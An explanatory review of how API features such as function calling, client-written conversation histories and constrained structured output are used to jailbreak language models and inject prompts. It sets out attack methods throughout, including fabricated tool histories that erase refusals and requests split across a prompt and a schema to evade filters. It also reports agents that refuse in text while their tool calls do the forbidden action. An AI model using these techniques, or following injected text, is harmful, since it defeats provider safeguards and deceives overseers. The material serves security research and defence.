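# Function calling, retrieval, long context and visible reasoning as attack surfaces in model APIs

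## What an API offers beyond chat, and who can attack through it

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their large language models through APIs. A developer's program sends text to the provider's servers, the model generates a continuation, and the servers return it. Most people know these models through a chat window, but an API also lets developers describe functions for the model to call, require answers in a fixed format, attach documents for the model to search, send very long inputs and, with some models, read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

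Providers also try to stop their models from helping with serious harm. They train models to decline harmful requests (refusal training), run separate classifiers, called filters, on inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. Attackers try to get around these defenses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Prompt* that most research on such attacks has looked only at the prompt a user types. But each feature beyond chat gives an attacker another way to put text into the model, get text out of it or constrain what it can produce.

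### One request, from start to finish

Four kinds of message pass through a typical API, which *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a user asking a chatbot whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night's basketball game. The developer's system message tells the model that it is a chatbot and can search the web. The question arrives as a user message. The model responds with an assistant message requesting a search. The developer's program runs the search and sends back the results as a tool message, and the model then generates a second assistant message saying that the 76ers won 121 to 105.

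Before the model receives these messages, the provider's software uses a chat template to join them into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Marker tokens show where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a study of attacks on these templates, describes the markers as boundaries that keep user text from passing for instructions. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the principle is the same. The model then continues the sequence one token at a time. One filter may check the input before it reaches the model, and another may check the output before it reaches the developer.

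Wallace and colleagues rank message roles by authority, with the system message highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own outputs, and tool results. They propose training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. A ranking of this sort, called the "chain of command", is still central to OpenAI's rules for its models, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

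But the model learns this ranking, and the software doesn't enforce it. Every token can influence every later one, whatever its role. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, where a database runs text from a web form as a command. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal representations of several models and found that the models represent text written in a user's style as user text, even when tool markers surround it. So the markers help, but an attacker who can't forge them may get much of the same effect by imitating a role's writing style.

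### The client can write the past

The application, not the model, decides which role each piece of text gets, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early version of those rules. The application's developer is usually the *API client*, meaning whoever sends requests to the interface. The client often controls the conversation history too, because many APIs keep no memory between requests. To continue a conversation, the client sends all of it again, including the model's earlier replies.

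Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the client always sends the full history and that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. This lets developers show the model a few sample answers in the style they need, restore a conversation from their own records, or cut out a long digression. It also lets an attacker submit an assistant message that the model never generated, or a result that no tool ever returned. The model sees only the sequence it is sent, so it has no independent record to check the history against.

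Providers now offer alternatives to client-managed history. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so later requests carry only the new messages. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes stored conversations and a way to chain each response to the last. By default, OpenAI returns the model's reasoning encrypted, so a client can send it back but not read it. Clients can still manage the history themselves, which an attacker would prefer to do.

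Some API clients can also add instructions with the highest level of authority partway through a conversation, an option ordinary chat users don't have. For several recent Claude models, Anthropic's API accepts new system messages after a user turn and gives them the same authority as the original system message.

### Three attackers

The person with the most control is the API client. Suppose a provider has trained its model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A client who wants the ending can write a conversation history in which the model has already revealed the endings of two other novels, then ask for a third. This is a *jailbreak*, an input with which a model's user gets it to produce what it was trained to refuse.

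An end user of someone else's application can also attempt a jailbreak, but with fewer tools. For example, a visitor to a car dealer's website who wants the chatbot to reveal a story's ending can only type into the chat box, perhaps asking the bot to play a librarian who loves to spoil plots. The dealer's program controls the system message, function descriptions and conversation history. Liu and colleagues therefore define their attacker as an API client "rather than an ordinary chat end user", and exclude applications that keep function descriptions on a server where clients can't change them.

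The third attacker never talks to the model, but plants text in a web page or document and waits for an application to read it. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, the model follows instructions hidden in data, against the wishes of its user or developer. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) give a harmless example in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They added a line to a Wikipedia article telling any AI assistant to squawk instead of summarising. When they uploaded the article and asked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for a summary, it squawked.

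The two kinds of attack call for different defences, mostly because they have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output and someone else may be harmed by it, while in a prompt injection the user is the victim. A filter that looks for dangerous chemistry would not catch an email that forwards the user's inbox to a stranger.

People mix up the terms, as the programmer and writer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison 2024). Researchers don't use them uniformly either. Wallace and colleagues also speak of *direct* prompt injection, where the end user rather than a third party tries to override the developer's instructions, for example by telling the car dealer's bot that it now gives gardening advice. NIST uses the same term, and calls injection planted by a third party *indirect*.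 Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection whenever it works by imitating a more trusted role.

The differences in vocabulary reflect a substantive disagreement. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats both attacks as conflicts between instructions. In a jailbreak, a user overrides a system instruction to be safe, and in a prompt injection, a tool result overrides the user. This account fits the visitor to the car dealer's website, but it fits the API client poorly, because the client writes the system message and can leave out the safety instruction. Wallace and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction. The client's obstacles are the model's training and any filters and monitoring the provider runs.

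This attacker is easy to overlook. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), which proposes a way to mark instructions by rank inside the model, assumes for simplicity that the model's provider and the application's builder are the same party. That's reasonable for a paper about protecting applications, but it excludes developers who attack the provider. Liu and colleagues instead take the provider's perspective and treat function descriptions, tool results and conversation history as untrusted whenever a client supplies them.

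### Between the chat box and the weights

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute exactly how each change to the input alters the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send and read text. Pelrine and colleagues argued that real APIs fit neither description, and used the term *grey-box* for access that goes beyond plain text generation but doesn't include the weights. Prefilling, where the client writes the first words of the model's answer, is also grey-box access. Pelrine's team tested three features that OpenAI had recently added or revised for GPT-4, and found ways to exploit each: function calling, document search, and fine-tuning, in which the client trains a private copy of the model further. They concluded that providers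 should test a new API carefully even when the model behind it has not changed.

Not everyone uses the label this way. NIST defines grey-box by how much the attacker knows about the system rather than by what the interface permits. Liu and colleagues call their attack black-box because they never see weights or output probabilities, even though the attack depends on function calling. So readers can't tell from "black-box" in a paper's abstract whether the attacker had a chat box or a full developer account.

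It is more informative to ask what a feature adds to plain chat. An attack surface is the set of channels and settings that an attacker can use. A channel is any route by which text enters or leaves the model. A feature can enlarge the attack surface in several ways.

| What the feature grants | Where it comes from | What an attacker may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A new input | Function descriptions, tool results, searched documents | Place text where a safeguard built for user messages may not look |
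| A new output | Function arguments, reasoning traces | Collect harmful text from somewhere other than the reply |
| Control over generation | Fixed output formats, forced function calls | Rule out some wordings, including those of a refusal |
| More room | Long inputs | Supply many worked examples, or bury a request |
| Feedback | Visible reasoning, stated grounds for refusal | Find out why an attempt failed and adjust the next one |

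Function calling appears in three of these rows, which may be why researchers have paid it so much attention. The least obvious thing an API provides is feedback. For example, when a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic's API also returns the category of policy that triggered the refusal. This helps developers handle the error sensibly, but it also tells an attacker which rule to evade. Attackers can use older API settings too. NIST notes that query access varies with how much the attacker can control generation (for instance, by making chosen tokens more or less likely) and how much information the API returns, such as the probability of each token.

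Of the three attackers, a client can use this whole attack surface, an end user can use whatever the application passes on, and a third party can usually use only the new inputs. The ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read, which NIST calls resource control, is enough for a prompt injection.

### Isolating the effect of a feature

To show that function calling makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, researchers need to send the same requests to the same model through both chat and function calls. Suppose a model complies with 80 of 200 harmful requests sent through function calls. This alone is weak evidence against function calling, since the model might have complied with 80 in chat too. If it complies with only 4 in chat, and nothing else differs, the extra 76 can be attributed to function calling.

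In practice, something else nearly always differs. A function call needs a description of the function, and that extra text might be enough to persuade the model by itself. A careful experiment therefore adds a third condition that puts the same description into an ordinary user message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* uses a strict control of this kind, though it studies whether models flag errors rather than whether they refuse. It keeps the passage under test and the question after it identical, and changes only the role around the passage. It also repeats the comparison across model families with different role markers, so an effect that appears in all of them can't be a quirk of one template.

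Pelrine and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 gave function results and retrieved text more weight than a user's message, which would have made those channels a new route for jailbreaks. The attack failed. They still advised repeating the test on later models, because the training that teaches a model to use such features could introduce the weakness.

### Counting successes

Most experiments report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the attack successful. The judge is usually another language model, because a study may produce thousands of responses and people would take too long to read them. It scores each response alongside the request, and the researchers choose the score at which an attack counts as successful.

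That choice can change the result a lot. Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only the 5s. By that standard, GPT-3.5, before any tampering, gave harmful answers to 63.7% of test requests, with an average score of 4.33. The remaining responses therefore averaged a little over 3, so many of them were partly harmful. If scores of 3 or more had counted, the rate for the same responses would have been at least 84%.

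Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when the true rate is low. A judge that wrongly marks 3 of every 100 refusals as compliance will report a rate of about 3% for a model that never complied. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 requests, and report rates of 0 to 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Differences within that range mean little. The figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's published model documentation rather than a new run, so the baseline isn't fully matched. A jump from that range to 50% would be far too large for judge errors to explain.

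The number of tries matters as much as the threshold. Ye and colleagues allow a single message for each request. Liu and colleagues count a success if at least one response crosses the threshold within a limited number of queries. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then each fails with probability $1-p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

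$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 2%, a single attempt usually fails, but the chance of at least one success is 64% over fifty attempts and 87% over a hundred. An API client can send a hundred requests with a short script, which is one reason providers monitor accounts as well as individual messages.

However, the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. An average of 2% across a benchmark could mean that every request works one time in fifty, or that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case a hundred attempts achieve no more than one. Using a benchmark average in the formula therefore tends to overstate what blind repetition achieves. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which human testers reached success rates of 100% against models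 with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

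## Function calling: harmful text in the arguments, and histories the client writes

The chatbot that looked up the 76ers' score did so through a function call. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, divide such a call into four steps:

1. The client sends the question with a function schema, which describes the function and the arguments the model must supply.
2. The model writes a call, which consists of the function's name and a value for each argument.
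3. The client's program runs the function and returns the result.
4. The model writes its reply.

Nothing runs until step 3, which doesn't involve the model, so the function doesn't have to exist. A client who only wants the text in the arguments can stop after step 2 and read it there. Arguments are therefore an output channel, much like the reply, except that the end user of an ordinary application never sees them. They can also be long, since developers use them for whole emails and computer programs as well as search terms.

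An end user might abuse an application's functions to harm the application, for instance by getting refunds they aren't owed. An API client might instead use the function arguments to extract text that the provider trained the model to refuse to write.

### Attacks on the application

Pelrine and colleagues built a GPT-4 assistant for a fictional food delivery service and gave it functions for fetching the menu, ordering a dish and checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund. They then acted as a malicious customer and asked for the assistant's function schemas, which it printed in full. An attacker can use schemas to choose which functions to target, though they usually aren't secret. The assistant also called whichever function the customer named, with whatever values the customer supplied, without checking that the values matched the types in the schema.

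The researchers also got the assistant to attack its own developer. It proposed a series of SQL injections, then submitted each one as the name of a dish, and every call returned "success". The service was fictional, so this shows that the assistant would send such an attack, not that a real database would have been vulnerable. GPT-4 sometimes declined calls that looked harmful, such as a money transfer to a new account, but the researchers found it easy to persuade.

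They advise developers to treat any function the model can call like any other publicly exposed interface. This is good advice because the developer controls step 3. Whatever the model wrote, the program can check that the dish exists and that the customer placed the order. Similarly, a refund function that looks up eligibility itself won't issue an ineligible refund, even if a user persuades the model to request one. Most of this protection comes from ordinary software security. But none of it restrains an API client who attacks the provider, because that client writes the program.

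### A jailbreak that failed, and a possible reason

Pelrine and colleagues tested the failed jailbreak in three ways. In one test, they told the assistant to trust a function that labelled every request safe. GPT-4 called the function, received the verdict "safe", and still refused. In another, a function returned the harmful request as its result, and GPT-4 answered it no more readily than in normal chat. Finally, they gave the food delivery assistant a company policy file requiring it to answer every question, including illegal and unethical ones, but this made no difference either. They tried individual conversations and did not measure success rates, so they could have missed a small effect.

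Wu and colleagues say that Pelrine's team passed harmful requests in as arguments and looked for harmful content in the model's final reply, whereas they think the weak point is step 2, when the model generates the argument. Their description fits the test with the function that labelled requests safe, but in the other two tests the troublesome text arrived as a function's result or in a document. In all three, though, the researchers did look for the harm in the reply.

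A further experiment complicates the explanation. Wu and colleagues first got GPT-4o to write harmful text in an argument, and then asked it to repeat the argument in its reply. This worked for 80% of requests on one attempt and 96% within five. So GPT-4o usually doesn't withhold harmful text from its final reply once that text is already in the conversation. They also built the attack into a customised version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI lets users configure with their own functions, and it succeeded on all 50 test requests.

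### Moving the answer into an argument

In this attack, the client describes a function under a fictional pretext and makes the harmful content one of its required arguments. In the description, the client also tells the model to begin the argument agreeably and to write at length, because models tended to keep arguments short. The client's user message only asks for the function to be called. The client then uses a *forced call*, a setting that makes the model call a function instead of letting it choose whether to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered some version of this setting.

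Wu and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on six models, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. For each request, another language model suggested five kinds of document the answer could be written as, such as a manual or a lesson plan. The researchers tried these in turn until one succeeded or all five had failed. They also ran two comparisons on three of the models, shown in the last two columns.

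| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts | Same text sent as chat | Model free not to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 88% | 100% | | |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 4% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% | | |

With five attempts, the attack beat three earlier attacks that disguise harmful requests as code to complete. With a single attempt, two of those three did better than it against GPT-4o.

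The chat comparison keeps the wording but removes the function call. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 49 of the 50 requests with the function call and none without it, so the pretext alone was not enough to make it comply. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the text moves to a different channel and the model can again reply with a refusal.

Making the call optional separates these. The function schema stays where it was, and the model decides whether to use it. For GPT-4o, success fell from 49 requests to one, which is no better than the six it managed in chat, so the forced call seems to account for practically the whole effect. The other two models are different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still complied with 17 requests, against none in chat, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 16, against two. For them the channel did some of the damage and the forced call did the rest. (A failure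 with the optional call could mean either that the model refused or that it just answered in ordinary text. The success rate counts both the same way.)

Wu and colleagues suspect that the channel matters because providers trained their models to refuse in chat but did much less of this training on function arguments. They had no access to the training data, so this is still a hypothesis, though it is consistent with their results. They also found that Google's filter for Gemini blocked about a third of the requests when they used two of the code-completion attacks, but none when they used function calls.

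### What a forced call leaves open

A forced call takes away the usual way to decline, which is to write an apology instead of calling the function. But the argument is free text, and the model can put its apology there. (With token masking, a client can rule out even that.)

Wu and colleagues tested a defence that makes use of this. They added a sentence telling the model to check whether the function is safe and, if it isn't, to return an apology as the argument. Placed at the end of the function description, this sentence cut the attack's success rate to 10% on the GPT-4 preview and to zero on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Placed at the end of the user message, it worked equally well for every model except GPT-4o, where half the requests still succeeded. The models could evidently recognise the requests as harmful, but they may have had no indication that they could refuse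 in an argument.

The attacker writes both the function description and the user message, so for this defence to work, the provider would have to insert the sentence into every request. The team didn't measure how many harmless calls the sentence would disrupt, or try an attack designed to get around it. A provider could instead remove the option to force a call, but honest developers use that option to make their programs reliable, and without it they would have to rely on prompting to get the model to make the call each time.

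### Five attempts that were not independent

The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro show how misleading it can be to extrapolate from a single attempt. It complied with 58% of requests on the first try. If attempts were independent and every request were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in five would be

$$1-(1-0.58)^5 = 1-0.42^5 \approx 0.99.$$

The observed success rate within five attempts was 86%. Of the 50 requests, 29 succeeded on the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, fewer than one of the remaining 21 requests should have failed four more times, but seven did. The success rate on those 21 must have been roughly 24% per attempt.

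One likely reason is that some requests were harder than others. Another is that later attempts may have been weaker, because the list of document types ran from most to least suitable. The published totals aren't detailed enough to separate the two explanations.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

The function in Wu's attack did nothing. An *agent* is a model that calls real tools in a loop and uses each result to choose its next step. Someone who misuses an agent may want it to commit fraud as well as describe it.

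*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the level of detail and adding hints. Each task needs two to eight tools. One tells the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The tools are stand-ins that return prepared results, so no email goes out. The benchmark gives partial credit for each step the agent gets right, so a jailbreak scores low if it leaves the model too impaired to finish the task.

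Many models carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and earned 82.2% of the available credit (its harm score). GPT-4o refused about half and scored 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but its score rose to 68.7% when the researchers applied a jailbreak template written for chatbots and lightly adapted for tools. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken model scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak left its competence essentially intact.

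Forced calls alone reduced refusals on most of the models that supported them, which agrees with what Wu's team found. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation, that some providers may implement a forced call by writing the beginning of the call for the model, which then continues from a point where it appears to have already agreed. Both explanations could be right. A system prompt that encouraged refusal also helped, though unevenly. With the jailbreak template, it cut GPT-4o's harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% but hardly changed Mistral's.

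Agents also make safety harder to measure. In *AgentHarm*, the judge has to read every message because an agent sometimes refuses only after it has run several tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models tested where the model's text refused the request while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt stressed safety. A safety test that checks only the reply text would count all of these cases as successful refusals.

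In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that refuse a harmful request in chat make an unsafe call when given tools. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for example because it filled in an approval field with a note that approval was being skipped. Among the requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

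Command R's 10% makes it look more careful than it was. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every call it made was unsafe, so the figure is low because it rarely used tools. The experiment also has a more general problem. Only the tool versions of the requests mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the channel. Unlike Wu's chat comparison, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

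Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' internal activations. They averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activation along this direction fell when tools were available. In all five, low activation predicted unsafe calls reasonably well. If you pick one unsafe and one safe case at random, the unsafe one has the lower activation 76 to 86% of the time. This roughly fits the guess by Wu's team that refusal training on chat only partly carries over to tools. But low activation can't be the only cause, because restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether.

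These results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems, because the *AgentHarm* scores are for models from 2024 and the largest model in Gupta's study has 70 billion parameters.

### Writing the model's side of the conversation

Forcing a function call influences the model's next output. A client who manages the conversation history can also change what the model appears to have said already, even without function calling.

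*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, by Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft (2025), describes the simplest version. The client submits a history in which the assistant has discussed a sensitive subject and offered to go into detail, followed by a new user message that accepts the offer. The history makes it appear that the model has already decided to help. The researchers tried this on 11 tasks, with up to five trials each, and checked the outputs by hand. Nearly every model they tested was vulnerable, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most tasks succeeded on the first trial. The older Llama 2 was the notable exception.

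The study reports no results for the same tasks without the fabricated history, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The tasks include recipes for ricin and working ransomware, which a model should clearly refuse, but also a foul-mouthed rant about inflation, which some models might have written without the fabricated history.

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The provider can keep the history on its own servers, although storing every conversation costs money. Alternatively, it can sign each reply cryptographically. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text, and the client sends the code back with the history. If the text has been altered, the code no longer matches. Neither remedy is straightforward for open-weight models, where the attacker runs the whole system.

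Even for an API, strict signatures would also block the legitimate uses of client-written assistant turns. A signature can show that the model wrote a call, but not that the returned result is genuine, because the client's program runs the function in step 3 and the provider never sees it happen.

### Fabricated tool histories

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas. They first reran Wu's attack on newer models, using the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. It still succeeded on 59% of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but only 5% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o it succeeded on 98%, the same rate Wu's team had found two years earlier. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the exact match is a coincidence, but there is no sign that GPT-4o had become harder to attack.

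Their own attack presents the task as work on a content filter. The client describes one function that generates test cases for the filter and another that checks them, and the first requires the harmful text as an argument. Neither function runs. If the model refuses, the client replaces the refusal in the history with a fabricated function call and a fabricated error message reporting that the test case failed the check. If the model makes the call but its text is too mild, the client keeps the call and adds a similar error. It then asks again, with a limit of three turns per conversation and three conversations, or nine requests in all.

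This attack succeeded on 99% of the JailbreakBench requests with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It does not rely on forced function calls, since the model can decline to make the call, so removing the option to force calls would not stop it.

Much of the improvement came from the pretext, not just the fabricated history. With a single request and no history, the new attack already had a success rate of 71% on GPT-5.4 and 79% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Claude, changing the story and the functions raised the success rate from 5% to 79%, and the history and retries together added the last 12 points.

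An ablation on a different set of 50 requests separates the effects of these ingredients better. The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time, but all four conditions below keep the content-filter pretext and allow repeated attempts.

| Condition | Average over six models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling, fabricated history | 99.67% | 98% |
| Function calling, no history | 92% | 88% |
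| Ordinary chat, fabricated history | 70% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat, no history | 42% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far that the channel itself affects compliance in fairly recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in ordinary chat, even with the fabricated history and all nine attempts, but complied with nearly all of them when the same material arrived through function calls. Not every model shows this gap. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with every request in ordinary chat too, once the client supplied the fabricated history. On average, the history added 28 points in chat and about 8 with function calling, where compliance was already high.

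### Why a fabricated history helps

A model continues the conversation it receives, and an earlier refusal makes another more likely, so the client deletes refusals from the history. The remaining history shows an assistant that has cooperated throughout and made a technical mistake. Developers normally have good reason to want models to fix failed calls, but here that behavior leads the model to treat its own caution as an error to fix.

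The history also spreads the request over several places. The topic is in a function description, the demand for harmful text is in the list of required arguments, and the pressure to try again is in an error message. A filter that checks each piece separately may flag none of them. Adding a system prompt with an instruction to consider the whole interaction stopped the attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not on several other models.

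Liu and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model whose chat template they could examine. When a client supplies functions, the template puts their descriptions in the system message, alongside the safety policy and strict rules for formatting calls. A request typed in chat goes in the user message. The client's function descriptions therefore appear in the section that models are trained to give the highest priority, and the requirement to produce a well-formed call may compete with the policy against harmful content.

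They didn't test this explanation. A test could move the function descriptions into the user message, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the success rate falls. Qwen3.5-9B is also hard to learn from because it resists so little. Wu's older attack succeeded on 99% of the JailbreakBench requests, and a rival attack that uses only classical Chinese prompts, with no functions, succeeded on all of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary models may assemble their inputs differently.

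### How far to trust the 99%

GPT-5.4-Nano, a small relative of one of the models under attack, judged the responses in these experiments. It scored each response from 0 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to a 100-point scale, and they counted a score of at least 60 as success, which is a moderate standard. The average score on JailbreakBench was about 77, and the success rate fell as the researchers raised the threshold, most steeply between 80 and 100. The evidence is much stronger that the attack gets some substantial harmful content from nearly every request than that it gets the most dangerous version.

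Retries could also inflate the result. The attack stops as soon as the judge awards 60 points, so each retry is another chance for the judge to mistake a failure for a success. This probably matters little, because the attack needed only 1.37 requests on average, and a separate classifier put the success rates at 98% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three members of the research team also graded Claude's responses to the smaller set of 50 requests, without knowing which attack had produced them. They found a success rate of 97%, compared with 98% from the automatic judge.

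## Structured output: when the format leaves no room to refuse

Besides forcing the model to call a function, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic APIs let the client specify the format of the model's text. For example, a program that reads emails and adds events to a calendar needs each event's name, date and list of participants under the same labels every time, because its code looks them up by label. Programs often exchange such data in JSON, a notation for labelled values, and the developer sets out the required labels and types in a *JSON schema*.

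Asking the model for JSON usually works, but even an occasional error, such as a missing date or a friendly opening sentence, breaks the program that reads the output. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its version of the feature, promises responses that match the schema, so that developers needn't check the format and retry.

OpenAI launched structured outputs in August 2024, but open-source tools could already do the same for open-weight models, as Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*. He had also been using the trick behind Wu's attack legitimately, describing functions he never intended to run so that OpenAI's models would return structured data.

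### Masking tokens

According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic guarantees the required format through *constrained decoding*, which at each step blocks every token that would break it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, describes the same method.

Before each token, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Normally the provider's software turns these scores straight into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. With constrained decoding, it first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid response. Let $m_i$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. The probability of token $i$ is then

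$$p(i)=\frac{m_i\,e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high-scoring tokens.

Once the format rules out a refusal, the probability the model gave to refusing has no effect on the output. Suppose the model gives 95% to the token "decline", 4% to A and 1% to B, and the format forbids "decline". The remaining 5% is scaled up to 100%, so A gets 80% and B gets 20%, and A is still four times as likely as B. The result would be the same if "decline" had started at 99.95%, with 0.04% for A and 0.01% for B.

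The software recalculates the mask before every token, so how much it restricts the model varies from field to field. If a field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "neutral", the mask blocks nearly every token. In a free-text field it blocks very few, so the model can write "I'm sorry" there. The model can't stop early, though, because the mask also blocks the token that ends the response until the structure is complete.

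A field with only one permitted value leaves the model no room to refuse, but it returns only text the attacker wrote. To learn anything harmful, the attacker needs a field where the model has some choice about what to write.

### Hiding the request in the format rules

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *data plane* (the prompt and the response) from the *control plane* (the format rules). An API client writes both the prompt and the format rules, but most safeguards check only the data plane.

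The attack has two stages. The format rules first force the model to write text chosen by the attacker, such as the harmful request followed by an agreeable opening. The model then reaches a free-text field and continues in the same direction. The effect is similar to that of a fabricated conversation history, except that the model did generate these words, because the format rules allowed nothing else.

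In the simpler version, the schema contains the whole request as a field's only permitted value, and the prompt is harmless. In the more elaborate one, the client splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful, and the model combines them.

The team tested 13 models on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without a filter, the split version succeeded on an average of 94.3% of requests across the benchmarks with GPT-5 and 99.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell in between. The answers were also detailed. Gemini's answers to the AdvBench requests scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with how convincing and specific the answer is.

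As a baseline, the researchers sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench directly to GPT-4o. Six got a harmful answer, a rate the study gives as 1.1% in one place and 1.2% in another. The split attack succeeded on 99.8% of the same requests. AdvBench has GPT-4o's lowest baseline, however, and across all five benchmarks the model gave harmful answers to about 15% of plain requests. The GPT-4o baselines can't be compared with the 94.3% figure, because GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-5 and the study reports no plain-chat baseline for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

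About 94% of GPT-4o's replies to the direct requests were short stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues think an external filter replaced the model's own answers with these refusals, though a model trained to refuse briefly would produce the same replies. If they are right, the attack may succeed more by hiding the request from a filter than by preventing the model from refusing.

### Checking the schema as well as the prompt

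A filter that reads schemas catches most of the simpler attacks. When the researchers had Meta's Llama Guard check the schemas, the average attack success rate across three models fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. But it flagged only 1.7% of the split attacks.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read the prompt and schema together. It flagged 24.2% of the split attacks, leaving 75.8%. This widely advertised figure is for one model, GPT-4o, on one benchmark, AdvBench. GPT-4o also wasn't the best guard in the experiment, since Llama Guard flagged 28.6% when it read both parts. When the attacker sent the two parts in separate requests, GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 5.3%, because the guard examined one request at a time. (Filters that read a whole exchange could at least see both parts.)

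It's unclear how much constrained decoding contributes to the split attack, because the attack is partly a word puzzle and puzzles can work without constrained decoding. In the same study, an earlier attack that breaks up a request within the prompt succeeded on 65.9% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, and moving its text into a schema raised this only to 74.1%. A good control would put the split attack's word list in an ordinary message with no format rules, but Zhang and colleagues report no such condition.

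### The same request, with and without a grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*. They sent models plain requests for malicious code, then sent the same requests again but required the output to follow a grammar, a set of rules that defines valid code. They used an ordinary Python grammar with nothing harmful in it. Since the wording of the requests stayed the same, the constraint is the obvious explanation for any difference.

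The table compares some of their results with those for the simpler attack by Zhang and colleagues. The Python rows use RMCBench, a benchmark of requests for malicious code, and the other rows use AdvBench, so only the two figures within each row are directly comparable.

| What the format permits | Model | Plain request | With the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, then free text | GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
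| Fixed text, then free text | GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Fixed text, then free text | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% |
| Python code only | GPT-5 | 32.1% | 55.5% |
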